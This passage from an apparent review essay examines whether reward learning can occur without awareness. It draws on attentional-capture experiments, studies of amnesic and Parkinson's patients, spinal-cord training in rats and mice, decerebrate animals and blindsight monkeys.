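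The overall effect is also small. Participants were right 53.4% of the time, which is less than one extra correct choice in 20. They did much better when grammar A was rewarded (58%) than when grammar B was (49%), so they seem to have preferred strings from grammar A regardless of reward. This preference can't explain the overall result, because it helped half the participants about as much as it hurt the other half. If we take the averages at face value, the preference shifted accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points in either direction, and learning raised it by about 3.5.

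The experiment also doesn't quite show instrumental learning without awareness of the rule, because people didn't discover a new action by being rewarded for it. During the memory task, the reward depended on which string came up, not on choosing one grammar over the other. People learned which strings went with reward, but they used this to earn more only later, after someone told them there was something to know.

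### Colours that signal more points

A reward can also change what catches people's attention. In a typical experiment, six shapes appear on a screen and the participant has to find the diamond and report the direction of a line inside it. One of the other shapes is usually coloured. The colour is irrelevant to the search, but it signals how many points the trial is worth. A correct answer might earn ten times as many points when the shape is blue as when it is orange. People often come to respond more slowly when the valuable colour is there, because it distracts them.

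Participants aren't rewarded for this slowness. In the version used in *Value-modulated attentional capture depends on awareness* (Garre-Frutos, Lupiáñez and Vadillo, 2025), they lost a full point for every millisecond of delay on a high-value trial. The effect looks like Pavlovian learning, in which the colour attracts attention just because it predicts a reward. Researchers have often assumed that people don't need to notice this connection.

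Garre-Frutos and colleagues first gave the task to 82 people without telling them what the colours meant. The valuable colour slowed them by only 1.4 milliseconds, which was not significant. In a second experiment with 162 people, the researchers told half of them what the colours meant and checked that they had understood. The valuable colour slowed the informed group by 14.7 milliseconds. It slowed the uninformed group by 3.9 milliseconds, which was again not reliably different from zero.

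The researchers then combined 59 results from their own and earlier work. Effects were much smaller when participants had not received instructions about the colours. In those studies, a small effect just reached significance in one analysis, but a Bayesian version of the same analysis gave moderate evidence for no effect. The estimated effect in those studies tended to be larger when training was longer.

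Heuer and Schubö (2025), in *Cueing distractors is effective when the incentive to suppress is high*, reached a different conclusion. They gave 50 people 1,280 trials each without explaining the colours, and asked them afterwards whether the size of the reward had varied systematically. Sixteen people described the rule correctly and were 7.2 milliseconds slower with the valuable colour. Twenty-eight had noticed nothing, but they were also slower, by 4.1 milliseconds, and this was significant. (The other six had a wrong theory, and the researchers left them out.)

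These results differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. The uninformed people in the second experiment of Garre-Frutos and colleagues slowed by 3.9 milliseconds, almost exactly as much as Heuer and Schubö's unaware people. The rough 95% range is −2 to 10 milliseconds for Garre-Frutos and colleagues and 0.4 to 7.8 for Heuer and Schubö. Both ranges are compatible with a real effect of about four milliseconds, which Heuer and Schubö had a better chance of detecting because they ran over four times as many trials per person.

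A single questionnaire at the end of a very long session is weak evidence that those 28 people were really unaware. Selecting unaware participants after the fact is also subject to regression to the mean, as in the masked gambles. The difference between the 16 aware and 28 unaware participants was not significant, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a real difference.

Another difference between the experiments may matter more. On half of their trials, Heuer and Schubö showed a signal that gave the colour and position of the coming distractor, and they encouraged people to use it. This gave their participants a reason to think about colour. In the experiments by Garre-Frutos and colleagues, people who hadn't heard about the points had no such reason.

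Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026), in *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, tested whether attention to colour could be enough. None of their 153 participants knew in advance what the colours meant. Half of them occasionally had to report the colour of the last distractor, and the other half which side it had been on. The valuable colour slowed the people who reported colour by 10.4 milliseconds, and those who reported position by only 1.2. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they knew about the rule. This suggests that telling people about the colours had worked partly by getting them to attend to colour, not only by giving them knowledge.

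The evidence for this is not especially strong. The difference between the groups was significant only in a one-tailed test (p = 0.025), though that test was planned in advance. The difference remained after adjusting for awareness, but people who knew more about the rule were also more distracted by the valuable colour, whichever group they were in. So attention and awareness both seem to matter. Some of the benefit of instructions comes from attention, so the fact that they increase the learning does not show that it needs awareness.

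Other experiments on Pavlovian learning mostly suggest that people need to be aware of the rule to learn it. In *I Think, Therefore Eyeblink*, a visual signal predicted a puff of air to the eye, and many people who didn't notice this never learned to blink at the right signal, even though their task made them attend to it. Telling people the rule greatly increased both awareness and blinking, which is better evidence that awareness matters than a correlation would be. Pavlov, Menger and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency awareness shapes neural responses in fear conditioning*, recorded brain activity while certain combinations of a spoken word and a vibration predicted a loud noise. Fifty people worked out the rule and 31 didn't, and only the aware group's brain responses reliably distinguished the combinations that predicted the noise from those that didn't. But the main planned comparison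 between the groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.072), and the clearest result came from an exploratory analysis. Greenwald and De Houwer, in *Unconscious Conditioning*, found an exception using strings of consonants that predicted the category of a following word. When people could see the strings clearly, they learned only if they were aware of the connection, but they also learned when the strings were too brief for most of them to see. Other researchers have since questioned whether that learning was really unconscious. If it was, people who see a cue clearly may rely on conscious reasoning about it, which would make awareness of the rule more important.

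## Reward learning in people with amnesia

People with severe amnesia offer another way to study learning without awareness of the reward rule. They can reason about what is in front of them, but they forget each session before the next, so they can't gradually build a conscious theory of the rule.

Amnesia mostly affects declarative memory, which is conscious memory for facts and events, such as the capital of France or yesterday's lunch. Implicit, or nondeclarative, memory shows only in what a person does. For example, a cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how. *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems* (Squire and Zola, 1996) traces declarative memory to the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and lies on the inner side of each half of the brain.

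Paul Reber (2013) points out that researchers usually define implicit memory by what it lacks. Some mean memory that doesn't depend on the medial temporal lobe, and others mean memory without awareness of what was learned. These definitions may not cover the same memories. A patient with a damaged hippocampus may still have some conscious knowledge of a task, so what she can still learn is not necessarily unconscious.

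*Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) retells the oldest example, an anecdote about the Swiss psychologist Édouard Claparède. He hid a pin in his palm and shook hands with an amnesic patient. The next day she refused to shake his hand. The punishment had changed her behaviour even though she no longer remembered it, but she had certainly felt it at the time.

### Eight pairs of objects

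The most thorough experiment of this kind is in *Robust habit learning in the absence of awareness* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005), which tested two patients, E.P. and G.P. Both had large lesions of the medial temporal lobe and could not form new declarative memories. On each trial, the patient chose between two objects. There were eight pairs, and in each pair the same object was always correct.

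A healthy adult can memorize the eight correct objects fairly quickly. E.P. and G.P. needed many weeks of sessions, but by the end they chose correctly on most trials. At the start of each session they still couldn't describe the task, the instructions or the objects.

A patient might remember for a minute or two which object had just been correct, and this could help when the same pair came up again. But that memory would be gone by the next session, so it can't explain the improvement over weeks.

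*An evaluation of the concurrent discrimination task* (Hood, Postle and Corkin, 1999) describes earlier studies in which amnesic patients learned poorly or not at all on object-pair tasks that monkeys with similar brain damage learned normally. Bayley and colleagues think habit learning is hard to study in people because people tend so strongly to pick up conscious knowledge. This tendency might also explain some of the failures, since a patient who keeps trying to remember the right answer may ignore a slight inclination to reach for one of the objects.

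After the training, Bayley and colleagues put all sixteen objects together and asked the patients to separate the eight correct ones from the rest. Anyone who remembered the correct objects could do this easily, but the patients' performance fell sharply.

This collapse suggests that what the patients had learned was tied to the original pairs. Suppose that choosing a cup over a toy car is always rewarded. A reactive learner might store a value for each object, say 0.9 for the cup and 0.1 for the car, and could then sort the sixteen objects by putting the ones with high values on one side. Another learner might store a value for reaching for the cup when it is next to the car. This learner would have no value to look up when it saw sixteen objects at once, so it would have to guess. The patients behaved like the second learner. The result doesn't show whether they had stored values at all,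 because a tendency to repeat a movement without any stored value, as in the habit model of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, would be just as tied to the old arrangement.

Shohamy (2009) found another kind of rigidity in amnesic patients. They learned normally which cue predicted which outcome, but kept using the same cue and giving the same response after the experimenters reversed the rule. The value rule would eventually correct this mistake, but it might take a long time if the learning rate were small.

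The sorting test may have been unfair to E.P. and G.P., however. It asked them which objects had been correct, which sounds like a question about the past, and they may have had nothing to say about the past while still preferring some of the objects. A patient called Boswell shows why the wording could matter. Actors treated him well, badly or neutrally in a series of meetings. A week later he couldn't recall any of them. But when experimenters showed him photographs of one of the actors and a stranger and asked whom he would like best, he chose the "good" actor almost 80% of the time and the "bad" one almost never, as Turnbull and colleagues report. What Boswell had learned carried over from live meetings to photographs, so not everything that amnesic patients learn from good and bad treatment is rigid. (This was probably closer to Pavlovian learning, since the actors had their roles whatever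 he did.)

The larger limitation is that Bayley and colleagues hid nothing from their patients. E.P. could see both objects, knew which one he had picked and found out straight away whether it was correct. He forgot all this later, but he may have been fully aware of each success when it changed his brain. Most adults can't remember learning to tie their shoes, but that doesn't mean they were unconscious at the time. The experiment shows that people can use what they learned from rewards without remembering the rewards or being able to state the rule, but it can't show that they would have learned anything from rewards they never noticed.

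We also don't know what the patients felt when they chose. E.P. may have had a conscious feeling that the cup was the better choice, like the people who chose grammatical strings by intuition. Asking him to describe the task wouldn't reveal such a feeling. The obvious objective test, showing him a pair and making him choose, wouldn't settle the matter either, because it is the task he had already learned.

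### Forecasting the weather from cards

In the weather prediction task, the learner forecasts the weather in an imaginary city. On each trial she sees one, two or three of four tarot cards, in one of 14 combinations, says "rain" or "sunshine", and finds out whether she was right. According to *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for*, the four cards go with rain 75%, 57%, 43% and 25% of the time. Remembering particular trials is not much help, because the same cards can be followed by rain on one trial and sunshine on the next.

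Knowlton, Squire and Gluck, in *Probabilistic classification learning in amnesia*, gave amnesic patients and healthy people three probabilistic classification tasks. Both groups improved at the same rate, from 50% correct to about 65%.

In 1996 Barbara Knowlton, Jennifer Mangels and Larry Squire also tested patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons that supply the striatum. The amnesic patients again learned the task normally but remembered very little about the training, while the Parkinson's patients remembered the training well but failed to learn the task. Squire and Zola report that people with Huntington's disease, which damages the striatum, also did poorly.

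The Parkinson's patients remembered far more of the training than the amnesic patients but did worse on the task. This comparison makes the result much stronger, because the amnesic patients' learning alone could be explained by the task being so easy that a little leftover memory is enough. So memory of the training is apparently neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the task, at least at first.

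*Effect of emotion on hippocampal-dependent associative binding* sums up the patient studies by saying that amnesic patients showed no deficit "at least during the first 50 trials". But Shohamy notes that the amnesic patients in the 1996 experiment fell behind later. Healthy people may start to benefit from conscious knowledge once they have seen enough cards.

They may also benefit from it from the start. Mark Gluck and colleagues analysed the choices of healthy learners and found that many used simple strategies, such as following a single card, which can work very well. Suppose that rain and sunshine are equally common, and that the strongest rain card appears on half the days. If it rains on 75% of the days with the card, it must rain on 25% of the days without it. A person who says "rain" when she sees this card and "sunshine" when she doesn't will be right 75% of the time. She would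 do better than the average learner in the experiment by Knowlton and colleagues, and she could explain her method in one sentence.

David Lagnado, Ben Newell, David Shanks and their co-workers then asked learners to rate how much they relied on each card. The ratings matched how the learners actually used the cards, which suggests they knew what they were doing. *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* reaches the same conclusion for children. Such insight doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided the choices, though. Someone who notices that she keeps saying "rain" to a certain card can report that she relies on it, even if the habit formed before she noticed it.

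In healthy people, too, accuracy and explicit knowledge can change separately. In *Paired-Associate and Feedback-Based Weather Prediction Tasks Support Multiple Category Learning Systems*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2016) cut the time for each training trial from 7 seconds to 3. People who learned by guessing and getting feedback ended up with less explicit knowledge, but the researchers detected no loss of accuracy. People who simply saw the cards together with the weather lost both. This is reasonable evidence that feedback can teach people more than they can report, although the study may have missed a loss of accuracy in the feedback group.

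The critics have shown that healthy people don't need an unconscious system to do this task, but they haven't explained how the amnesic patients did it. Perhaps the patients kept a simple rule in mind during the session and lost it afterwards. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* provides some support for this from another feedback task. Patients with hippocampal damage learned poorly, but what they did learn corresponded to rules they could state when questioned carefully afterwards, so they had apparently kept some conscious knowledge despite the damage.

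A more radical reply is that amnesic patients have a single memory system with an unusual learning rate, rather than having lost one system and kept another. *Rapidly Measuring the Speed of Unconscious Learning* considers this possibility. Shanks and his colleagues had fitted patients' data with a lower learning rate than normal, but this paper's subtitle is "Amnesics Learn Quickly".

A very high rate would produce roughly the pattern in the weather task. With a learning rate of 1, the learner always expects whatever happened last time. If she sees only the card that goes with rain 75% of the time, she will say "rain" on 75% of trials and "sunshine" on 25%, and she will be right

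0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time

A slower learner eventually says "rain" every time and is right 75% of the time. The fast learner does well early because she needs only one trial to form an expectation, but she never gets past 62.5%. This difference would neatly explain why some patients start normally and then fall behind. It fits less well with E.P. and G.P., who took weeks to learn pairs in which one object was always correct, and it does not by itself explain why Parkinson's patients showed the opposite pattern.

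### When feedback comes a few seconds late

In the object-pair and weather tasks, people find out almost immediately whether they were right. Karin Foerde and colleagues (2013) tested whether the timing of feedback matters. Patients with damage to the medial temporal lobe learned normally which cue went with which outcome when feedback was immediate, but did worse than healthy people when it came a few seconds later. Parkinson's patients again showed the reverse, learning poorly from immediate feedback and normally from delayed feedback.

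In *Feedback Timing Modulates Brain Systems for Learning in Humans*, Foerde and Shohamy (2011) had earlier found the same thing in Parkinson's patients. In brain scans of healthy people, the striatum was more involved when feedback was immediate and the hippocampus when it was delayed. Someone watching the choices would see no difference between the two kinds of learning.

We would expect a short limit on delay if the striatum strengthens whichever connections were active just before the reward. This limit restricts what implicit learning could achieve outside the laboratory, where the reward for a good decision often comes hours later.

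The patients' poor learning from delayed feedback doesn't show that people need awareness to learn from it. People with amnesia can usually keep something in mind for several seconds if nothing distracts them, so the patients were probably still aware of the cue and their answer when the feedback arrived, even though they lacked a working hippocampus.

In *Probabilistic value learning in medial temporal lobe amnesia*, Palombo, Patt and colleagues (2021) found that six amnesic patients did poorly on a simple task with uncertain rewards, so delay isn't the only thing that makes learning harder for them. If reactive learning depended only on the striatum, the patients should have done well.

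One explanation is that feedback teaches two things at once. Patt, Palombo and colleagues, in *Hippocampal Contribution to Probabilistic Feedback Learning*, analysed a task in which students saw a stick figure and predicted whether it would win a dollar. A student could learn which *answer* pays off for that figure, or how often the *figure* wins. For the answers, Patt and colleagues used the ordinary value rule, counting a right answer as a reward of 1. For the figures, they used a similar rule that ignores what the student answered:

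new chance of winning = old chance + learning rate × (1 if the figure won, or 0 if it did not − old chance)

Suppose both numbers start at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.2, and the student answers "no" to a figure that then wins. The value of answering "no" falls to 0.4 because the answer was wrong. The figure's estimated chance of winning rises to 0.6. A planner could use this estimate because it describes the world rather than the student's own action.

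Brain scans by Patt and colleagues suggested that the hippocampus helps compute the error in the value of actions. They had expected it to handle only facts, and the striatum to handle actions. If the scans are right, hippocampal damage could impair reactive learning directly, so a patient's failure on a task wouldn't show that the task requires conscious memory. *Motivational Biases in Go and Nogo Learning From Immediate Versus Delayed Feedback* describes a similar overlap, since electrical signals on the scalp reflect prediction errors with both immediate and delayed feedback.

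Recent work also makes it harder to separate implicit learning from the hippocampus. *Differential effects of bilateral hippocampal CA3 damage on the implicit learning*, a 2024 study of amnesic patients with damage to one part of the hippocampus, concerns sequences of events rather than reward, but it reviews earlier findings that damage to the medial temporal lobe impairs even implicit learning of complicated sequences. In *Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory*, Qasim, Panov and colleagues (2026) recorded from inside the brains of neurosurgical patients without amnesia while they gambled for money. Each gamble came with its own picture, and the patients were more likely to recognize a picture later if the reward had been better than expected. Reward learning and declarative memory evidently share information in an undamaged brain. Trying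 to study one without the other in people with amnesia may therefore mislead researchers about how either normally works.

### Gambling without remembering the cards

The Iowa card game, in which two decks pay more per card but lose money overall, should be a good test of whether people can learn to choose well without remembering what each deck has cost them. The results conflict:

| Study | Amnesic patients | How many came to prefer the good decks |
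|---|---|---|
| Turnbull and Evans (2006) | 1, after a stroke | 1 |
| Gutbrod and colleagues (2006) | 11, with damage to the basal forebrain or the medial temporal lobe | 2 |
| Gupta and colleagues (2009) | 5, with damage to the hippocampus on both sides | 0 |

The successful patient in the first study, SL, played once a week for three weeks and did at least as well as healthy people each time, even though the researchers changed which decks were good between sessions. He couldn't recall anything about the earlier sessions and didn't recognize the examiner. Turnbull and colleagues also describe a man with Alzheimer's disease, Mr. A, who had profound memory problems but played consistently better than chance over three weeks.

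The patients in the second study had to wait ten seconds between cards so that the researchers could measure their bodily responses, while SL did not. Gupta and Duff (2009), in *Declarative memory is critical for sustained advantageous complex decision-making*, therefore tested their five patients both with a six-second wait and without one. They failed to learn either way. (This was a wait between one choice and the next, so the result doesn't contradict the finding that late feedback impairs learning.)

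Another possibility is that amnesic patients gamble badly because they can't imagine their future and so become impulsive. Rosenbaum, Kwan and colleagues tested this idea in a person with amnesia and found no support for it (*No evidence of risk-taking or impulsive behaviour*).

The game may be too hard for the learning abilities these patients still have. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* suggests that the game demands more of the hippocampus than the weather task does, because the player has to combine varying wins and losses into an overall judgement of each deck. The value rule could do this in principle, because the value of a bad deck would drift towards its average of −$25 a card and the value of a good one towards +$25. But a player who divides 100 cards equally between the decks takes only 25 from each, and meets the rare $1,250 fine in deck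 B only two or three times. By contrast, E.P. and G.P. had weeks of practice with outcomes that never varied.

Only three of the seventeen patients in the table learned, and the one in the single-case study may have been reported because he was unusual. For most of the others, losing declarative memory was enough to impair their play. This supports Maia and McClelland's view that healthy players rely on what they can consciously remember about the decks, though other effects of the brain damage can't be ruled out. The results from SL and Mr. A suggest that some people can learn without such memories. They don't show that either man learned without conscious experience, since both could see every win and loss, and either may have had a gut feeling about the decks.

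Patients with hippocampal damage still reacted to the game, even though they failed at it. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, they sweated more before they chose a card and after they saw the result, while patients with frontal damage showed hardly any change. The frontal patients tended to prefer the risky decks, and the hippocampal patients had no preference. So a bodily reaction before a choice is not enough to make someone choose well. This is a problem for the idea that such reactions guide healthy players before they know which decks are good.

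## Learning in animals with parts of the nervous system cut off or removed

The patients with amnesia forgot their rewards, but they were awake and attentive when each reward came. In animal experiments, however, surgeons can disconnect or remove the parts of the nervous system on which awareness most probably depends. If a rat's spinal cord can still learn after it is cut off from the brain, that kind of learning doesn't need a brain, and most researchers infer that it doesn't need consciousness either.

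This last step assumes that if an animal has a brain, whatever its spinal cord can do alone doesn't require consciousness. Mason and Lavery state this assumption explicitly and support it by pointing out that damage to the nervous system outside the brain doesn't impair consciousness in people. They leave open whether an animal that never evolved a brain could be conscious.

That evidence shows that a brain can be conscious without help from the cord, but the cord might still have experiences of its own. A woman with a severed cord will say that she can't feel a pin in her foot. But her brain controls her speech, and the signal from the pin never reaches it, so she would say the same even if her cord felt the pin. The idea that a spinal cord has feelings is strange, and nothing in the experiments supports it, but they don't rule it out. It is clearer that the rat lacks awareness, in the sense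 of conscious access, of what happens below the cut. Its brain gets no nerve signals from there, so the rat can't deliberately use that information.

The assumption is more controversial further up the nervous system. Mason and Lavery also assume that mammals and birds need the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, to be conscious. Bjorn Merker argued in 2007 that consciousness is possible without the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the cerebrum in mammals.

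### Training a severed spinal cord

James Grau and his co-workers at Texas A&M University cut the spinal cords of rats in the upper back and train the hind legs, often the next day. *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation* describes the apparatus. The rat rests in an opaque tube with its hind legs hanging down, and a wire on one paw hangs above a salt solution. When the leg extends, the wire touches the solution and completes a circuit, and a computer turns on a shock to a muscle in the leg. The shock makes the leg flex, which lifts the wire out and ends the shock.

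Flexing in response to a shock is a reflex, so the researchers look at how long the leg stays up. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews the results. The "master" rat, whose leg position controls the shocks, holds its leg up for longer and longer, so it gets less shock. A second, "yoked" rat gets a shock whenever the master does, whatever its own leg is doing. Its leg also jerks up at each shock, but doesn't stay up any longer as the session goes on.

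Both cords receive the same shocks, so a difference in shocks can't explain the result. But the yoked legs could still hang lower on average even if no cord learned anything, because legs may vary in how much shock they need to stay up. A master automatically gets as much shock as its own leg needs, while its partner gets an amount that suits another rat, which would sometimes be too little.

A later test answers this objection. The researchers give both groups of rats, and a third group that has never been shocked, shocks that depend on each rat's own leg position. The masters learn faster than the third group, so they have kept something from the first session. Exposure to shock alone can't explain this, since the yoked rats had just as much of it and do worse. Mason and Lavery add that a rat that has learned with one leg learns faster with the other.

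Cutting the cord doesn't isolate it completely from the brain, because the two still share a blood supply. Grau and colleagues describe an experiment in which injuring one side of the brain made rats hold their hind legs unevenly, even though their spinal cords were already severed. Serum from brain-injured rats had the same effect on healthy rats. But a substance in the blood could hardly carry second-by-second information about whether one leg was up or down, so the shared blood supply is unlikely to explain the masters' learning.

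### Why the yoked rats fail later

The yoked rats failed to learn at all, although Grau and colleagues had expected them to learn as fast as rats that had never received a shock. Six minutes of irregular, uncontrollable shocks can block learning 24 hours later, even if the shocks went to the opposite leg or the tail.

The value rule doesn't predict this failure to learn. Suppose uncontrollable shocks have given both leg positions a value of −1, and the learning rate is 0.5. If shocks then come only when the leg is extended, two shock-free periods with the leg up would raise the value of that position to −0.25, while the extended position would stay at −1. The cord should therefore soon start keeping the leg up. Since it doesn't, the earlier shocks must have damaged the cord's ability to learn.

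Grau and colleagues think that uncontrollable shocks overexcite the pain circuits in the cord, leaving little capacity for further change. The effects of capsaicin, the irritant in chili peppers, support this explanation, since it also excites these circuits and impairs learning. Naltrexone, a drug that blocks opioid receptors, temporarily restores the ability to learn. Rats that get controllable shocks first are protected against the effects of uncontrollable ones.

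Intact animals can show a similar failure after uncontrollable shocks, which psychologists call learned helplessness. The rats with severed spinal cords show that this kind of failure can occur without the animal concluding that nothing it does makes any difference, though intact animals may fail for other reasons.

### What the cord learns, and where it stores it

Grau and colleagues report that the start of the shock, not its end, produces the learning. So the leg stays up because the shock punishes extending it, rather than because lifting it brings relief.

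They explain the learning by the signals the cord receives about the leg's position. A master rat's leg is in much the same position every time a shock starts, while a yoked rat's leg could be anywhere. The cord might therefore learn that a certain position goes with shock. On this account, the learning is close to Pavlovian. The shock already makes the leg flex, and the position, acting as a cue, comes to trigger flexion too.

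The spinal cord is capable of Pavlovian learning. In one of the group's experiments, a weak shock to a hind leg predicted a strong shock to the tail, and the weak shock came to reduce the rats' reflex response to heat on the tail. The rats learned less about the weak shock if a more noticeable stimulus came with it. Psychologists usually explain this effect, called overshadowing, by attention. Since it also occurs in the cord below the cut, one stimulus can reduce learning about another without anything most people would call attention.

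Some of what the master learns is stored in the leg rather than the spinal cord. After 30 minutes of training, Grau's group removed the part of the cord that this learning requires, and the leg still stayed up. Cutting the nerve to the leg before training prevented learning, but cutting it afterwards made no difference. The leg dropped only when the researchers blocked the chemical signal from nerve to muscle, and they found signs that training had strengthened this connection. But this change in the leg can't explain why training one leg helps the other, or why shocks to the tail stop a leg from learning.

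### Headless insects and genetically modified mice

*Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training* traces the design with master and yoked animals back to the zoologist Adrian Horridge, who used it in the early 1960s to show that headless insects could learn to hold up a leg. A headless insect is not quite equivalent to an animal with a severed spinal cord, because insects have clusters of neurons throughout the body that control much of their movement. According to *On the Role of the Head Ganglia in Posture and Walking*, some insects can still fly, turn themselves the right way up and groom with their hind legs after losing the clusters in the head, though they walk badly or not at all.

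A team led by Aya Takeoka used a similar design to find out which neurons in the spinal cord are responsible (Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, 2024, *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*). RIKEN, Takeoka's current institute in Japan, describes the experiments in *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*. Mice whose leg position controlled the shocks learned within 10 minutes to keep the leg high enough to avoid them, but their yoked partners did not. The next day, the two mice in each pair swapped roles. The mice that had learned still held their legs up, although this no longer affected the shocks.

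The team then tested six kinds of genetically modified mice, each with a different group of spinal neurons disabled. Mice without one group, on the side of the cord nearest the back, did not learn, but silencing that group the day after training had no effect on what mice had already learned. A second group, on the belly side, was needed for remembering. When the researchers silenced it the day after training, the mice behaved as if they had never learned anything. Stimulating it while the mice repeated the task made them reach the safe position 80% faster.

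This seems to conflict with the finding that a rat's leg stays up after the relevant part of the spinal cord is removed, but the difference is most likely due to timing. Grau's group removed the tissue immediately after training, when the stronger connection at the muscle could still hold the leg up, while Takeoka's team silenced the neurons a day later.

The experiment shows only that the cord associated a shock with leg position. RIKEN describes the shock as an "unpleasant feeling", but the experiment doesn't show whether anything felt unpleasant, and the usual assumption about severed cords implies that nothing did.

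### Animals with only part of a brain

Other experiments leave some of the brain connected to the body. A decerebrate rat has lost the cerebrum and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that passes signals to the cortex, but it still has its brainstem. A decorticate rat has lost only the cortex. Mason and Lavery review what such animals can learn:

| Animal | Operation | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
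| Rat | Decerebrate | Stop turning uphill, because turning brings a shock to the tail | Learned |
| Duck embryo | Decerebrate | Flex a foot to avoid a shock to the wing | Learned |
| Pigeon | Removal of the cerebrum | Peck a key for food | Learned |
| Rat | Decerebrate | Climb onto a platform to get out of water | Failed |
| Rat | Decorticate | Climb onto a platform to get out of water | Learned |

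In the first task, the rat starts on a slope with its head pointing downhill. Rats normally turn round in this position, but the decerebrate rats learned to suppress the movement when it brought a shock. They learned from punishment to change something they already did. Mason and Lavery can't tell whether the duck embryos' foot movement was a new action or an altered reflex, though it isn't an obvious reflex response to a shock on the wing.

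The pigeon experiments are the most relevant here because the birds worked for food. Cerutti (2003) describes a version in which a key was sometimes red and sometimes yellow. The pigeons got food after a varying number of pecks when the key was red, but none when it was yellow. Pigeons without a cerebrum can learn to adjust their pecking to a light of this kind.

Mason and Lavery call these pigeons decerebrate, but the operation removes only the telencephalon (the cerebrum). It leaves the thalamus in place, which the standard operation on rats removes. The pigeons therefore had more of the brain left than the decerebrate rats did, so their success doesn't show that a brainstem alone is enough to learn from food.

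The pigeons may also have learned something simpler than that pecking brings food. Pigeons naturally approach and peck at things that signal food. Grau and colleagues mention that if a coloured light regularly comes with grain, a pigeon will go to the light even when the light is some way from the grain and going there means eating less. A red key that often comes before food could attract pecks in the same way, through Pavlovian learning. An experimenter could test this by adding a yoked pigeon. If it pecked just as much, the first pigeon's pecking wouldn't show that it had learned from the consequences of its pecks.

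The rats in the water had a harder problem, since they had to find a platform and climb onto it. The decerebrate rats' failure is only weak evidence that the task requires awareness, because the operation also damages movement and the senses, and an animal can't learn from an escape it never happens to make. Mason and Lavery suggest that researchers seldom study new actions in decerebrate animals because these animals do so little spontaneously that researchers have hardly anything to reward.

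The decorticate rats succeeded, but we can't assume that they were unconscious, because Merker's argument applies directly to them. Even researchers who think decerebrate rats feel no pain treat decorticate rats differently. According to Mason and Lavery, a decorticate rat needs anaesthesia for further surgery, while a decerebrate one is generally thought not to. So the two results together fit the view that rats must be conscious to learn a new escape route, but they fit equally well if the decerebrate rats were too badly impaired to learn one.

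One observation suggests that decerebrate rats learn less from harm than their reactions imply. When something injures them, they cry out, lick or bite the injured spot, and try to escape or attack. As soon as it stops, they go back to grooming, and unlike intact rats, they don't avoid the experimenter afterwards. Yet the rats on the slope did learn from shocks. Perhaps punishment can change a particular movement in a decerebrate rat without teaching the rat to avoid the source of the harm.

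### Monkeys that learn from cues in a blind field

Damage to the primary visual cortex impairs vision but leaves the rest of the brain able to learn. When researchers damage this area on one side of a monkey's brain, the monkey appears blind on the opposite side of its visual field. *Informative Cues Facilitate Saccadic Localization in Blindsight Monkeys* (Yoshida, Hafed and Isa, 2017) explains why such monkeys resemble human patients with blindsight. The monkeys can locate a stimulus when they have to choose where it is, but they fail to report the same stimulus when they are allowed to answer that there was nothing. As with the patients, a sceptic could say that the monkeys see the stimulus faintly and answer cautiously.

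In *Emergence of visually-evoked reward expectation signals in dopamine neurons* (2017), Takakuwa, Kato and colleagues showed monkeys a cue in the part of their visual field left blind by damage to the cortex, then gave them drops of juice. The monkeys began to lick in anticipation when the cue appeared, and their dopamine neurons began to respond to it in line with the expected reward. When the researchers inactivated the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes, the monkeys licked less. The cue's effect therefore seems to have depended on a route that bypasses the damaged cortex.

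This method has an advantage over masking, because a cue in a blind field needn't be brief or faint. But the monkeys could taste the juice, and they got it whatever they did, so the experiment is evidence for Pavlovian learning about a cue that they probably didn't consciously see.

In *Visual instrumental learning in blindsight monkeys*, Kato, Zeghbib and colleagues (2021) made the outcome depend on the monkeys' behaviour. The monkeys moved their eyes around a blank screen with a hidden target area. When their gaze entered it, a visual signal that predicted juice appeared in either the normal field or the blind one. The monkeys learned where to look even when the signal was in the blind field.

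However, they didn't learn the most efficient way to get there. Wherever a search began, they learned to finish with a particular eye movement from a particular point. We would expect a reactive learner to do this at first, because value spreads back to earlier steps only gradually.

This is close to the missing experiment in which a person learns a new action from a reward she never notices. The signal indicated that the monkeys had found the target, and they probably didn't see it. But a signal can only go on predicting juice if juice sometimes follows, and the monkeys could certainly taste the juice. They might have learned where to look from the juice even without the signal. To measure what the signal contributed, one would have to compare these monkeys with others that got the juice after the same delay but without a signal. Monkeys also move their eyes all the time, so these monkeys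 learned where to direct a familiar movement, not how to make a new one.

### Altered reflexes and new actions

Spinal experiments provide little evidence about learning from reward. Nearly all of them used shocks, and food can't easily reward a spinal cord that has no connection to the mouth. In the best-known experiments with food or drink, the brain was still connected to the spinal cord during training. Jonathan Wolpaw and his colleagues gave monkeys fruit juice for making a spinal reflex stronger or weaker. After long training, they cut the cord above the part that produces the reflex, and the change remained. But *Metaplasticity and behavior* explains that the brain had detected the relation between reflex and reward, and the cord had only stored the result.

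Another experiment shows how broad the behavioural definition of reward is. Rats with a partial injury in the neck received an electrical pulse to the spinal cord whenever electrodes detected activity in a muscle of the weakened forelimb. This improved the limb's recovery, and the benefit lasted for weeks after training ended. The pulse counts as a reward because it strengthened the activity that triggered it, but there is no reason to think the rats enjoyed it. Some fibres from the brain had survived the injury, so the result doesn't show that the spinal cord can learn from reward without the brain.

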